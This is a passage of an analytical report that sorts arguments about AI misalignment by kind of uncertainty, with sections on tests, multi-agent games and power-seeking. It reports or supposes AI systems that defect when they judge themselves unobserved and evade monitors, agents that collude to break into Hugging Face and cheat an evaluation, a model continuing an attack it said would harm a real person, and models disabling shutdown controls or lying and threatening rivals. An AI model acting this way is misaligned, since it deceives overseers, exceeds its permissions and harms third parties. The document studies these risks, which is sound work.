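If an AI with a hidden goal cannot distinguish tests from real use, the 90% threshold may keep it from defecting. In the earlier example, one situation in five is observed. Suppose the observed situations are all tests, and that every real situation looks real but only a quarter of tests do. When a situation looks real, the AI's credence that it is unobserved is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 94%, so it defects. The overseer will catch it if it defects in a test, but there is a 94% chance that its first defection will be in real use. If at least 45% of tests looked real, its credence would stay below 90% and it would not defect.

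Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can remove every detectable difference between training and deployment. An AI could not work on anything new if it met only situations that it could have met in training. A deployed AI might also notice that it has been running for longer, has more memories, or is no longer changed by training. It could also wait for the answer to a calculation that nobody could have completed during training.

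Deterrence is also harder when an opportunity is rare and valuable. If G is as large as L, the threshold falls to 50%, so an AI that expects one situation in five to be a test will defect even if every test is perfectly realistic. To deter it, the overseer would need to observe at least half of such opportunities, and the most dangerous ones, such as control of a power grid, are the hardest to stage convincingly.

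Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Access to the real internet made the July tests more realistic but exposed real people to attack. UK AISI no longer allows this access by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but may make them easier for an AI to recognise as tests.

Making an AI less sure whether it is being tested reduces some failures and worsens others. An AI that tries to avoid correction will behave better in real use if it suspects a test, but one that excuses harm because its target is probably simulated will behave worse. Mythos 5 resembled the second case, so making it less sure what was real could have worsened its behavior.

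The overseer can instead observe more of what happens after deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If the overseer monitored half of all real use in the example and the AI could not tell which half, the AI would be only 50% confident during real use that it was unobserved, even if it recognised every test. However, monitoring also has to detect the misconduct it covers. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

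### Training that does not depend on being watched

Developers could also try to make the AI's belief about observation irrelevant to its choices. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed", and says it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. An AI that followed this advice would not wait for an unobserved moment to misbehave, or treat a suspicion that its target was simulated as permission to attack.

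Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. An AI that always behaves well therefore gets the same rewards as one that behaves well only when observed, and the data do not favour one over the other, as with the two goals in CoinRun. Hubinger and colleagues add that once an AI is fully devoted to passing its tests, training has little effect on its underlying goal. Correcting a defection may also make the AI better at avoiding detection instead of changing that goal.

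Developers can partly measure whether such training has worked by running the same scenario with and without cues that reveal a test and comparing what the model does. A large difference would show that its good behaviour depends on being watched. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test in both versions. The comparison is therefore better at exposing models that react to obvious cues than at ruling out an AI that assumes it is being watched until it has strong evidence otherwise.

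## Arguments that need several interacting agents

Some predicted failures involve several AI systems, or several of the organisations that build them, and leave everyone in the group worse off. Each party has to guess what the others will do, but this interaction uncertainty explains only some of the failures, as two standard games show.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In both games, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate.

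| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one cooperates | 0 for the cooperator, 4 for the other | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 1 each | 3 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. An agent that knew the other's choice in advance would still defect, so the failure depends on conflicting incentives and doesn't require uncertainty.

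In the stag hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If p is the probability that the other agent will cooperate, cooperating has an expected value of 4p and playing safe has a value of 3, so an agent cooperates only if p is above 3/4. At 60% it plays safe, even if the other agent was willing to cooperate. This failure to cooperate depends on uncertainty about the other agent.

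The removal test needs care in such games because each agent's choice depends on the other's. If both agents plan to play safe, telling each of them the other's plan gives neither a reason to change. A better test is to let one agent move first while the other watches. In the stag hunt, the second agent will copy the first, so the first cooperates and both get 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second agent will defect whatever the first does, so the first defects too.

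Repetition can turn one game into the other. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Two conditional cooperators, which cooperate until the other agent defects, earn 30 points each on average. An agent that always defects earns 13 against a conditional cooperator, which earns 9, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. Conditional cooperation is the better choice if the other agent has more than a one in 18 chance of being a conditional cooperator too, so lasting mutual defection requires each agent to be very pessimistic about the other.

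### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals. Agents fail to cooperate in both *miscoordination*, where they have the same goal, and *conflict*, where their goals differ. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market. These categories do not match the kinds of uncertainty. For example, both games above count as conflict, since each agent cares only about its own payoff.

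Miscoordination usually depends on some gap in knowledge, but not always on ignorance of what the other agents will do. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a case that does depend on such ignorance, called accidental steering. Suppose three agents each raise the output of a shared machine by 4 units, and the machine starts to break down above 10. No agent could cause the breakdown alone, and each would have held back if it had known about the other two.

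Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents lacked knowledge about the world. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. Knowing how the others would vote would not have helped the agents, because they needed the others' facts.

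In another of these experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. Some groups later worked out that their instructions conflicted, agreed to a truce and asked a human to decide. Mythos 5 groups did this in 98% of 120 runs, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or not at all. The conflict was worse because the agents did not know one another's instructions. Learning them can stop the sabotage, but the instructions remain incompatible until somebody changes them.

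Uncertainty among agents makes collusion harder, because sellers can keep prices high more easily when they know more about one another's plans. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods, all with the same costs and each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Collusion does depend on the ignorance of whoever is meant to stop it, since a regulator who could see and cancel every such agreement would prevent the harm.

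### Competition between AI developers

According to a common argument, AI developers will neglect safety because each fears losing to its rivals if it is more careful than they are. The argument can have the structure of either game, depending on how large the shared danger is.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that rushes alone is sure to win. If the winner has rushed, there is some risk of a disaster that costs each developer 100. Their expected payoffs at two levels of risk are:

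| Developer's choice | 3% risk, rival careful | 3% risk, rival rushes | 8% risk, rival careful | 8% risk, rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 5 | −3 | 5 | −8 |
| Rush | 7 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

At a 3% risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers rush even if they know each other's plans. At 8%, it is a stag hunt, in which being careful is best if the rival is careful too. A developer will then be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 5/8. The game changes at 5%, where the expected loss from a disaster equals what a developer gains by rushing alone.

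Suppose the true risk is 8%, both developers believe it is 3%, and each expects the other to rush. They will still rush if they learn the true risk but keep distrusting each other, or if each is guaranteed that the other will be careful but still believes the risk is 3%. Either the wrong estimate or the distrust is enough to make them rush, so the test has to remove both at once.

The developers could also estimate the risk correctly and still face a dilemma, because most of the damage from a disaster may fall on other people. A 3% risk that both developers find acceptable may be far too high for the public. In that case the failure depends on the difference between the harm to the developers and the harm to everyone, and giving the developers better information would not prevent the failure.

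Companies that use AI may face a similar choice. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous systems to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep humans involved, so a company that insists on human approval could lose business to one that does not.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that individually aligned systems can form a harmful group. An experiment supports this claim only if each agent was aligned to begin with and one agent working alone does not fail in the same way.

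Shen, Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (April 2026). They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers took these tasks from cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, such as one against a lender that had increased its profits through discrimination. In the other two, an AI software team built a program to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unethical choices could improve the business result in every task.

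With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused some requests, which earned full marks for ethics, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap.

The single agents were mostly aligned by this standard. When asked how to sell more painkillers, they averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while teams averaged 3.4, so working in a team made an existing failure worse in this task. The result also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone, so its teams could not score much lower. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task.

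Several patterns in the transcripts may explain the gap. Agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually didn't. When an agent objected to a proposal, others ignored its emails and stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) later examined the causes more closely, using five Claude models and teams of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

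The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running Mythos Preview than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

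Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents' average advantage over teams fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

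Their attempts to close the gap work as a rough removal test:

| Change to the team | What it supplies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | Knowledge of what the others are doing | Partial and unreliable |
| Review of each part | A second opinion on that part | Unreliable |
| Written safety specification | A shared statement of the safety goal | Modest and inconsistent |
| Safety lead | One agent with the job of checking the whole program and permission to change any of it | Good on most models |
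| Specification and lead together | Both of the above | The most reliable |

The group chat did not close most of the gap, as it should have if the agents' uncertainty about one another had been the main cause. Ignorance of the facts can't explain everything either, because some agents saw harm and ignored it because it lay outside their assigned task. Changing what one agent had to do helped most. The test is imperfect, since a chat may leave out things the agents need to know, but it suggests that this failure depends more on how the manager divided the work than on interaction uncertainty.

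### Conformity in large groups

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, May 2026) studied groups of usually 50 agents that each had to support one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated its own, with no memory of earlier steps. The study tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, from political questions to cats and dogs.

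They found that one formula described nearly all the choices. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent picks the first opinion with probability

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h is its own leaning. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 6%. That is below the 10% who hold the first opinion now, so the majority grows and the group stays on the side it would not have chosen from an even start. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.4, the probability would be 17%, and the group would drift back.

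For β = 2, the boundary between the two outcomes is at h = 0.27. The share of opinion pairs on the side where a group can get stuck was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the GPT model. In one test, 35 added agents with fixed opinions switched a group of 50 to a new opinion, which the group kept after the added agents left.

This is weak evidence of misalignment, because the researchers call a group misaligned whenever it settles on the opposite of its usual leaning. A group that ends up preferring cats to dogs may meet that definition without harming anyone. The initial change of opinion also doesn't require a group, since De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could sway a single agent by showing it an invented majority. But the new opinion does need a group to persist, because agents without memory maintain it by showing it to one another.

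The agents also saw the whole list of current opinions, so they had no interaction uncertainty about them. They may have treated the majority as evidence about which answer was better. A useful removal test would be to tell the agents that the researchers had assigned the starting opinions arbitrarily.

### A shared energy reserve

A July 2026 experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the two games. Four copies of a model each managed one electricity user, and all four users shared a reserve. Each agent had to keep its own supply going for as long as possible. It could store energy, use less, add to the reserve or draw from it. The agents saw the level of the reserve and knew that heavy use could damage it, but they could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals.

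The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and stops refilling when it is empty. Together, the agents needed 11 kWh per round from it. The researchers varied the refill rate and measured the *reserve gap*, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a share of that level:

| Demand relative to the fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
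| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At 120%, the agents emptied or nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The fastest refill at that setting was about 9.2 kWh, so they could have kept the reserve roughly steady by each giving up only about half a kilowatt-hour of their 10 kWh nightly demand.

The agents' selfish goals do not fully explain the result. The researchers calculated that four selfish agents who planned well would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95. With a factor of 0.90, which gives less weight to the future, they would drain it about as much as the models did. Patience therefore affects the outcome, which it would not do in a simple prisoner's dilemma.

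The experiment cannot show whether the agents drained the reserve because they were uncertain about one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior. More reasoning reduced Gemini's gap from 46% to 10%, which points to poor planning in that model, but it did not help the other two models. No run had one agent managing all four users, so a single agent might have drained the reserve as well. The agents also undermined the supply they were trying to protect, so they may have lacked the skill to protect it rather than had the wrong aim.

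### The OpenAI agents incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was not designed to study groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

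The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They reasoned that it would help the group find ways to cheat on the evaluation, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

This was collusion, but the agents probably weren't aligned to begin with. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that an agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so a single agent could also have tried to cheat. But METR concluded that the group reached several goals that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time.

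The removal test shows that the attack depended on a false belief about the scoring, while the cheating did not. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the answers the evaluation asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. If they had known there was no such check, they would have had little reason to attack and could still have cheated straight away.

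The risk would have been lower if the agents had not known about one another. Some gave their peers' participation in the attacks as a reason to continue, and they could not have learned of it without finding the message board.

### Testing and organising the whole group

Tests of single agents do not predict how a team will behave, so developers need to test the team as well. They should give the same task to one agent for comparison, and measure the effects on anything the agents share, such as the energy reserve. Anderson reports that the documents developers publish about new models contain very few tests with several agents. Even thorough testing has limits, because a deployed agent will meet other companies' agents in combinations that nobody has tried.

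When the agents all work for the same designer, she can make one of them responsible for the overall result, but that agent also needs to see the whole system and have permission to change it. The separate reviewers that Srinivasan and colleagues tried had less scope and were less reliable. Assigning responsibility is less useful when agents work for different owners, since neither player in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to look after the joint result.

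### Incentives and commitments

Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. In the example of the two developers, suppose the risk is 3% and a regulator fines any developer that rushes. A fine between 2 and 5 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, so developers that trust each other enough will be careful. A fine above 5 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. The size of the fine needed also depends on how many violations the regulator can detect. If it detects only half of them, the fines have to be twice as large.

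Training also creates incentives, sometimes by accident. Anderson reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business contest. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

In a stag hunt, if one agent binds itself to cooperate and the other can verify this, the other will cooperate too. A partial commitment also helps. If each agent puts down a deposit of 1 point that it loses by playing safe, the payoff for playing safe falls from 3 to 2, and the confidence each agent needs that the other will cooperate falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

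In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that commits unconditionally to cooperating gives the other a reason to defect and get 4 points. The commitment has to be conditional, like a contract that binds neither side until both have signed. With the payoffs above, a contract that fines any defector more than 1 point makes cooperation the best choice for both. Two AI developers could similarly agree to a testing standard that applies only once both have accepted it, provided outsiders can check whether they comply.

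Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make commitments also allows threats and extortion, and that an agent may bind itself to a mistake. The possible safeguards they list include keeping humans involved and limiting agents' power to commit.

Measures that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. A private channel let the sellers fix prices, but one might also have let the energy users share their reserve. Anderson describes a similar tension in training, where agents that readily defer to a group may join its misconduct, while agents that stick to their own tasks may come into conflict with each other. A designer therefore has to decide which agents should cooperate, and on what, before giving them the means.

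## Arguments that fit none of the four kinds or more than one

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents do badly even though neither is ignorant of anything. A well-known argument about a single AI may not depend on ignorance either. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, most final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its options open. An AI might therefore resist people even if it knew everything relevant about them and the world.

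### Counting goals in a small world

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this thesis into theorems about Markov decision processes. In a slightly simplified version of its main example, a robot can switch itself off for good, enter a left-hand room with one resting place, or enter a right-hand room with two. It can move between the two places on the right, but it can never leave a room. Every action has only one possible result, the robot sees the whole map, and there are no other agents. The robot cares only about its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward and stays there.

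There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these end states:

| Where the highest reward is | Number of assignments | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Being off | 6 | Switches itself off |
| Left-hand room | 6 | Goes left |
| Right-hand room | 12 | Goes right |

The robot stays on under 18 of the 24 assignments. With n resting places instead of three, it would stay on under n/(n + 1) of the assignments.

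The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a resting place produces one that makes staying on the best choice. Each reward function that favours switching off therefore has at least one corresponding reward function that favours staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

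POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the value of the best policy, and subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2. In the right-hand room its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. The same paper describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so the definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. This can happen because a few reward functions with a lot to gain can raise the average.

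### A difference of goals without ignorance

The removal test has little to remove here, because the robot already knows everything about its problem:

| Knowledge supplied | Effect on the robot's refusal to switch off |
|---|---|
| The robot learns what its designer values | None, because it follows its own reward function |
| An observer learns the robot's reward function | None, although the observer can now predict the choice |
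| The designer learns the robot's reward function before deployment | Vanishes, if she then corrects it or withholds the robot |

The figure of 18 in 24 describes the ignorance of someone trying to predict the robot. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. Turner and colleagues point out that their results also hold for a single known reward function, but in that case the results describe how many of its permutations favour staying on. If the actual function gives the highest reward to being off, the robot will switch itself off, however many permutations favour staying on.

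The argument requires a difference of goals, in which the robot does better by staying on and the designer wants it off. This difference often comes from an error, such as the designer writing down the wrong reward or training instilling a goal she did not intend. In those cases the argument depends on her model uncertainty, and instrumental convergence explains why a small error could have large effects.

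But she could also know about the difference and deploy the AI anyway, perhaps because she expects a rival to do the same. Or the AI may do exactly what she wants and harm other people. Suppose a company has an AI buy up a town's water rights and resist every attempt to stop it. The residents, the company and the AI may all know what is happening. This failure can occur without any of the four uncertainties, but it is not misalignment, because the company gets what it wants. An argument that an AI will harm the public therefore doesn't have to assume that its designer is ignorant of something, unlike an argument that the AI will unexpectedly defy her.

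### Which goals training produces

Designers do not pick reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They suppose that the agent reaches a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Training puts no limits on the rewards there, so the swapping argument applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it can revisit often enough for them to outweigh a single visit to the shutdown state, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

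The proof assumes a patient agent, non-negative rewards and a finite world. Its most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. The same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalise. Almost every function that fits 1,000 examples of addition gets the remaining sums wrong, yet trained networks often get them right.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection with a human example. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but it does not follow that this person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making crime more likely.

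Thorstad also changes the environment by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three resting places elsewhere, the highest reward is in Dreamland under 75% of assignments. Anyone who trusts this count should expect most agents to end up there, which would be an easy solution to the problem. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see all nine states as much the same. But then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states on each side, and this applies to the original count as well.

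An agent will also not necessarily pursue everything that would help it. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He thinks language models understand morality well enough to make extreme errors less likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That answer is weak evidence about behaviour, since Mythos 5 continued its attack under conditions in which it said the attack would harm a real person. Thorstad's first point is stronger, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence to resisting shutdown needs substantial further assumptions.

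Philosophers disagree about how much follows even if goals are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds only three biases: towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible would lose time by acquiring wealth or technology.

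Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He compares options by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that each leaves available. If one set includes all of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so survival tends to give it the larger set. He and Gallow disagree partly about how often real choices have this form. Tarsney accepts that most involve trade-offs, so that neither set includes the other. He expects his results to be most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

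Current models rarely use such means in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's cloud credits. The models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models produced about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. These results count against the idea that trained goals behave like random ones. But the tasks offered the models little power, so they do not test the situations where Tarsney expects convergence to matter most.

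### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

An agent can know all the facts and rules and still not know what they imply. Anyone who understands multiplication has all the information needed to decide whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, but few people could work it out without a computer. Philosophers call this *logical uncertainty*. It doesn't fit naturally into any of the four kinds, because in standard probability theory, everything that follows from what an agent already knows has probability 1.

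Decision problems have the same difficulty. Badings and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case, even when the model is completely known. Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem solvable, but the resulting policy may be worse.

Logical uncertainty can also lead to misalignment. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. A designer who wrote such a rule by accident might know that buckets block the view and that the agent could pick one up, yet fail to conclude that wearing one would earn the reward. To see this, she would have needed to work through the consequences of her rule rather than learn more facts about gardens.

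An overseer who cannot tell what an AI will do may be in the same position. The AI's developer has all of its parameters, even though it is natural to treat the AI's goals as a hidden state. Together with the input and the random seed, those parameters determine the output. But the AI might meet too many situations for the overseer to work out in advance what it would do in all of them. We can still apply the removal test by supplying the result of a calculation instead of a fact about the world.

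### Moral uncertainty

A designer might know exactly what everyone prefers and still be unsure what an AI should do when those preferences conflict. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) traces this uncertainty to a more basic doubt about whether moral facts exist.

In one of Worley's examples, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Giving Alice the cake and Bob the pie would satisfy both. But suppose the AI is certain that the Golden Rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", is a moral fact. It reasons that because Alice wants others to go without cake, she should go without it too. It applies the same reasoning to Bob, so nobody gets cake or pie. If there are no moral facts, correcting the AI's belief removes the failure, which makes this a case of model misspecification. Worley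 recommends building AI that stays open on whether moral facts exist, since mistaken certainty either way could make it act against people's values.

A designer who stays uncertain between moral theories also has to compare their values, which may have no common unit. Suppose she gives a 60% probability to a theory on which some policy is worth 10, and 40% to another on which it is worth −5. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so the policy looks good. But if she multiplies the second theory's figures by four, which changes nothing within that theory, the expected value becomes −2. She could not learn which scale to use from more information about the policy's effects. Moral uncertainty therefore resembles uncertainty about a reward function only if there is some basis for comparing the theories' values.

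### Preferences with no fact behind them

Specification uncertainty assumes that a designer has definite preferences that she has not managed to write down. Worley points out that human values may be partial or inconsistent. Someone who prefers cake to pie, pie to fruit and fruit to cake has no ranking for an AI to discover, and any reward function will contradict at least one of her preferences.

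Preferences can also be vague. In the coffee example, the polished corridor is worth 8.5 − 0.05L points if a spill subtracts L points for the customer, so it ties with the carpet's 7 when L is 30. Suppose the customer has no settled view of how bad a spill is, and any figure from 20 to 60 would fit everything she thinks. Then no fact determines which route she prefers, and there is no true figure to use in the removal test. Asking her to decide would change her preferences instead of revealing them, which would alter the payoffs that the test is supposed to hold fixed.

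The test still works if every reasonable way of settling the question gives the same answer. If her view were vague only between 40 and 60, the carpet would be better at every figure in that range, and a robot that took the corridor would clearly be acting against her preferences. If the answers differ, we must also decide whose way of settling the question counts before we can call the robot aligned or misaligned.

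### Turning one kind into another

The four kinds are also less separate than their names suggest. An analyst can often rewrite one as another:

| What the robot does not know | Usual label | Possible new label | How to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the slip rate is 0.05 or 0.10 | Model | State | Add an unseen "floor type" to the state |
| Whether the floor is wet today | State | Outcome | Treat the robot's belief as the state, which sensor readings change by chance |
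| Whether the second robot is in the corridor | Interaction | Outcome | Treat it as a random five-minute delay |
| Where the slip rate lies between 0.05 and 0.10 | Model | Interaction | Let an imaginary opponent choose the rate |
| Whether this trip will end in a slip | Outcome | State | Let a hidden number, fixed before the trip, decide |

Badings and colleagues describe general versions of several of these conversions. For instance, a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. With the faulty moisture sensor, the robot's probability that the floor is wet starts at 20% each morning, then moves to about 5% with probability 0.76 or to about 67% with probability 0.24. The robot always knows its own belief, so the only remaining uncertainty is chance.

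Some conversions add assumptions that change the best decision. Turning an unknown slip rate into a hidden floor type requires a probability for each type. If the robot assigns 90% probability to a rate of 0.05 and 10% to 0.10, the corridor is worth 7.35 points, more than the carpet. If an imaginary opponent chooses the rate instead, as in robust dynamic programming, it chooses 0.10 and the carpet is better. Treating the second robot as a random delay assumes that it will not respond to what the first one does. No conversion helps with a possibility that nobody has thought of, because an analyst cannot add it to the state or include it among an opponent's options.

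The labels therefore depend on how the analyst has written the problem, but the effect of supplying a particular fact depends less on this. If the robot learns that the slip rate is 0.10, it takes the carpet whether we call the rate a rule or a hidden part of the state.

The answer can change if the test supplies a whole category instead of a single fact. Suppose the robot has no sensor, and "the state" includes only whether the floor is wet. Revealing the state lets the robot use the corridor on dry days and the carpet on wet ones, for an average of 7.4 points, though it still spills coffee on 4% of days. If the state also includes the hidden number that determines each slip, revealing it prevents every spill and raises the average to 8.72. An analyst should therefore settle the model before starting the test and report the missing fact along with its label.

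### Other ways to sort

*Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* sorts uncertainty by whether it belongs to a human or a machine and whether it stays internal or is put into words for someone else. This scheme helps with failures of communication. If a model calls a command "probably safe", a user may take this as a considered judgment, although the model may have learned the phrase because raters liked cautious answers. Telling the user how often commands described this way are safe would remove the misunderstanding. But the scheme does not distinguish the chance of slipping on a wet floor from not knowing how large that chance is, and the two call for different remedies.

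Another approach sorts failures by the stage of development at which they arise. Thorstad's discussion separates rewards that designers specify wrongly, goals that generalise wrongly from training, and misaligned goals that escape detection. A developer may find these categories easier to use because they show her which part of her work to examine. However, one gap in knowledge can cause failures at several stages. A rater who cannot see a hidden error may reward the wrong behaviour during training and then miss the resulting goal in a later review. Sorting by stage would count two problems, while the removal test would show that letting the rater see the error prevents both. Neither approach covers the company that buys up the town's water, because the AI works as intended and the conflict is between people.

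## Choosing a mitigation that fits the kind of uncertainty

Once an analyst knows which kind of uncertainty an argument depends on, the next step is to resolve that uncertainty or limit the harm it causes. A measure that works on one kind usually does little about the others and can make one of them worse. In this table, "model" covers both a wrong goal and a wrong picture of the world.

| Mitigation | Kind it addresses | Kinds it leaves untouched | Kind it can make worse |
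|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs and a vote | Outcome: chance in the AI's own choices | State, interaction | Model: a mistake that most runs share wins more often |
| Reversible actions and caps on losses | Outcome | Model, state and interaction, although it limits the damage they do | None, if the cap covers all copies of the AI together |
| Weaker optimisation of the proxy | Model: errors in the proxy | State, interaction | Outcome: the AI's choices become more random |
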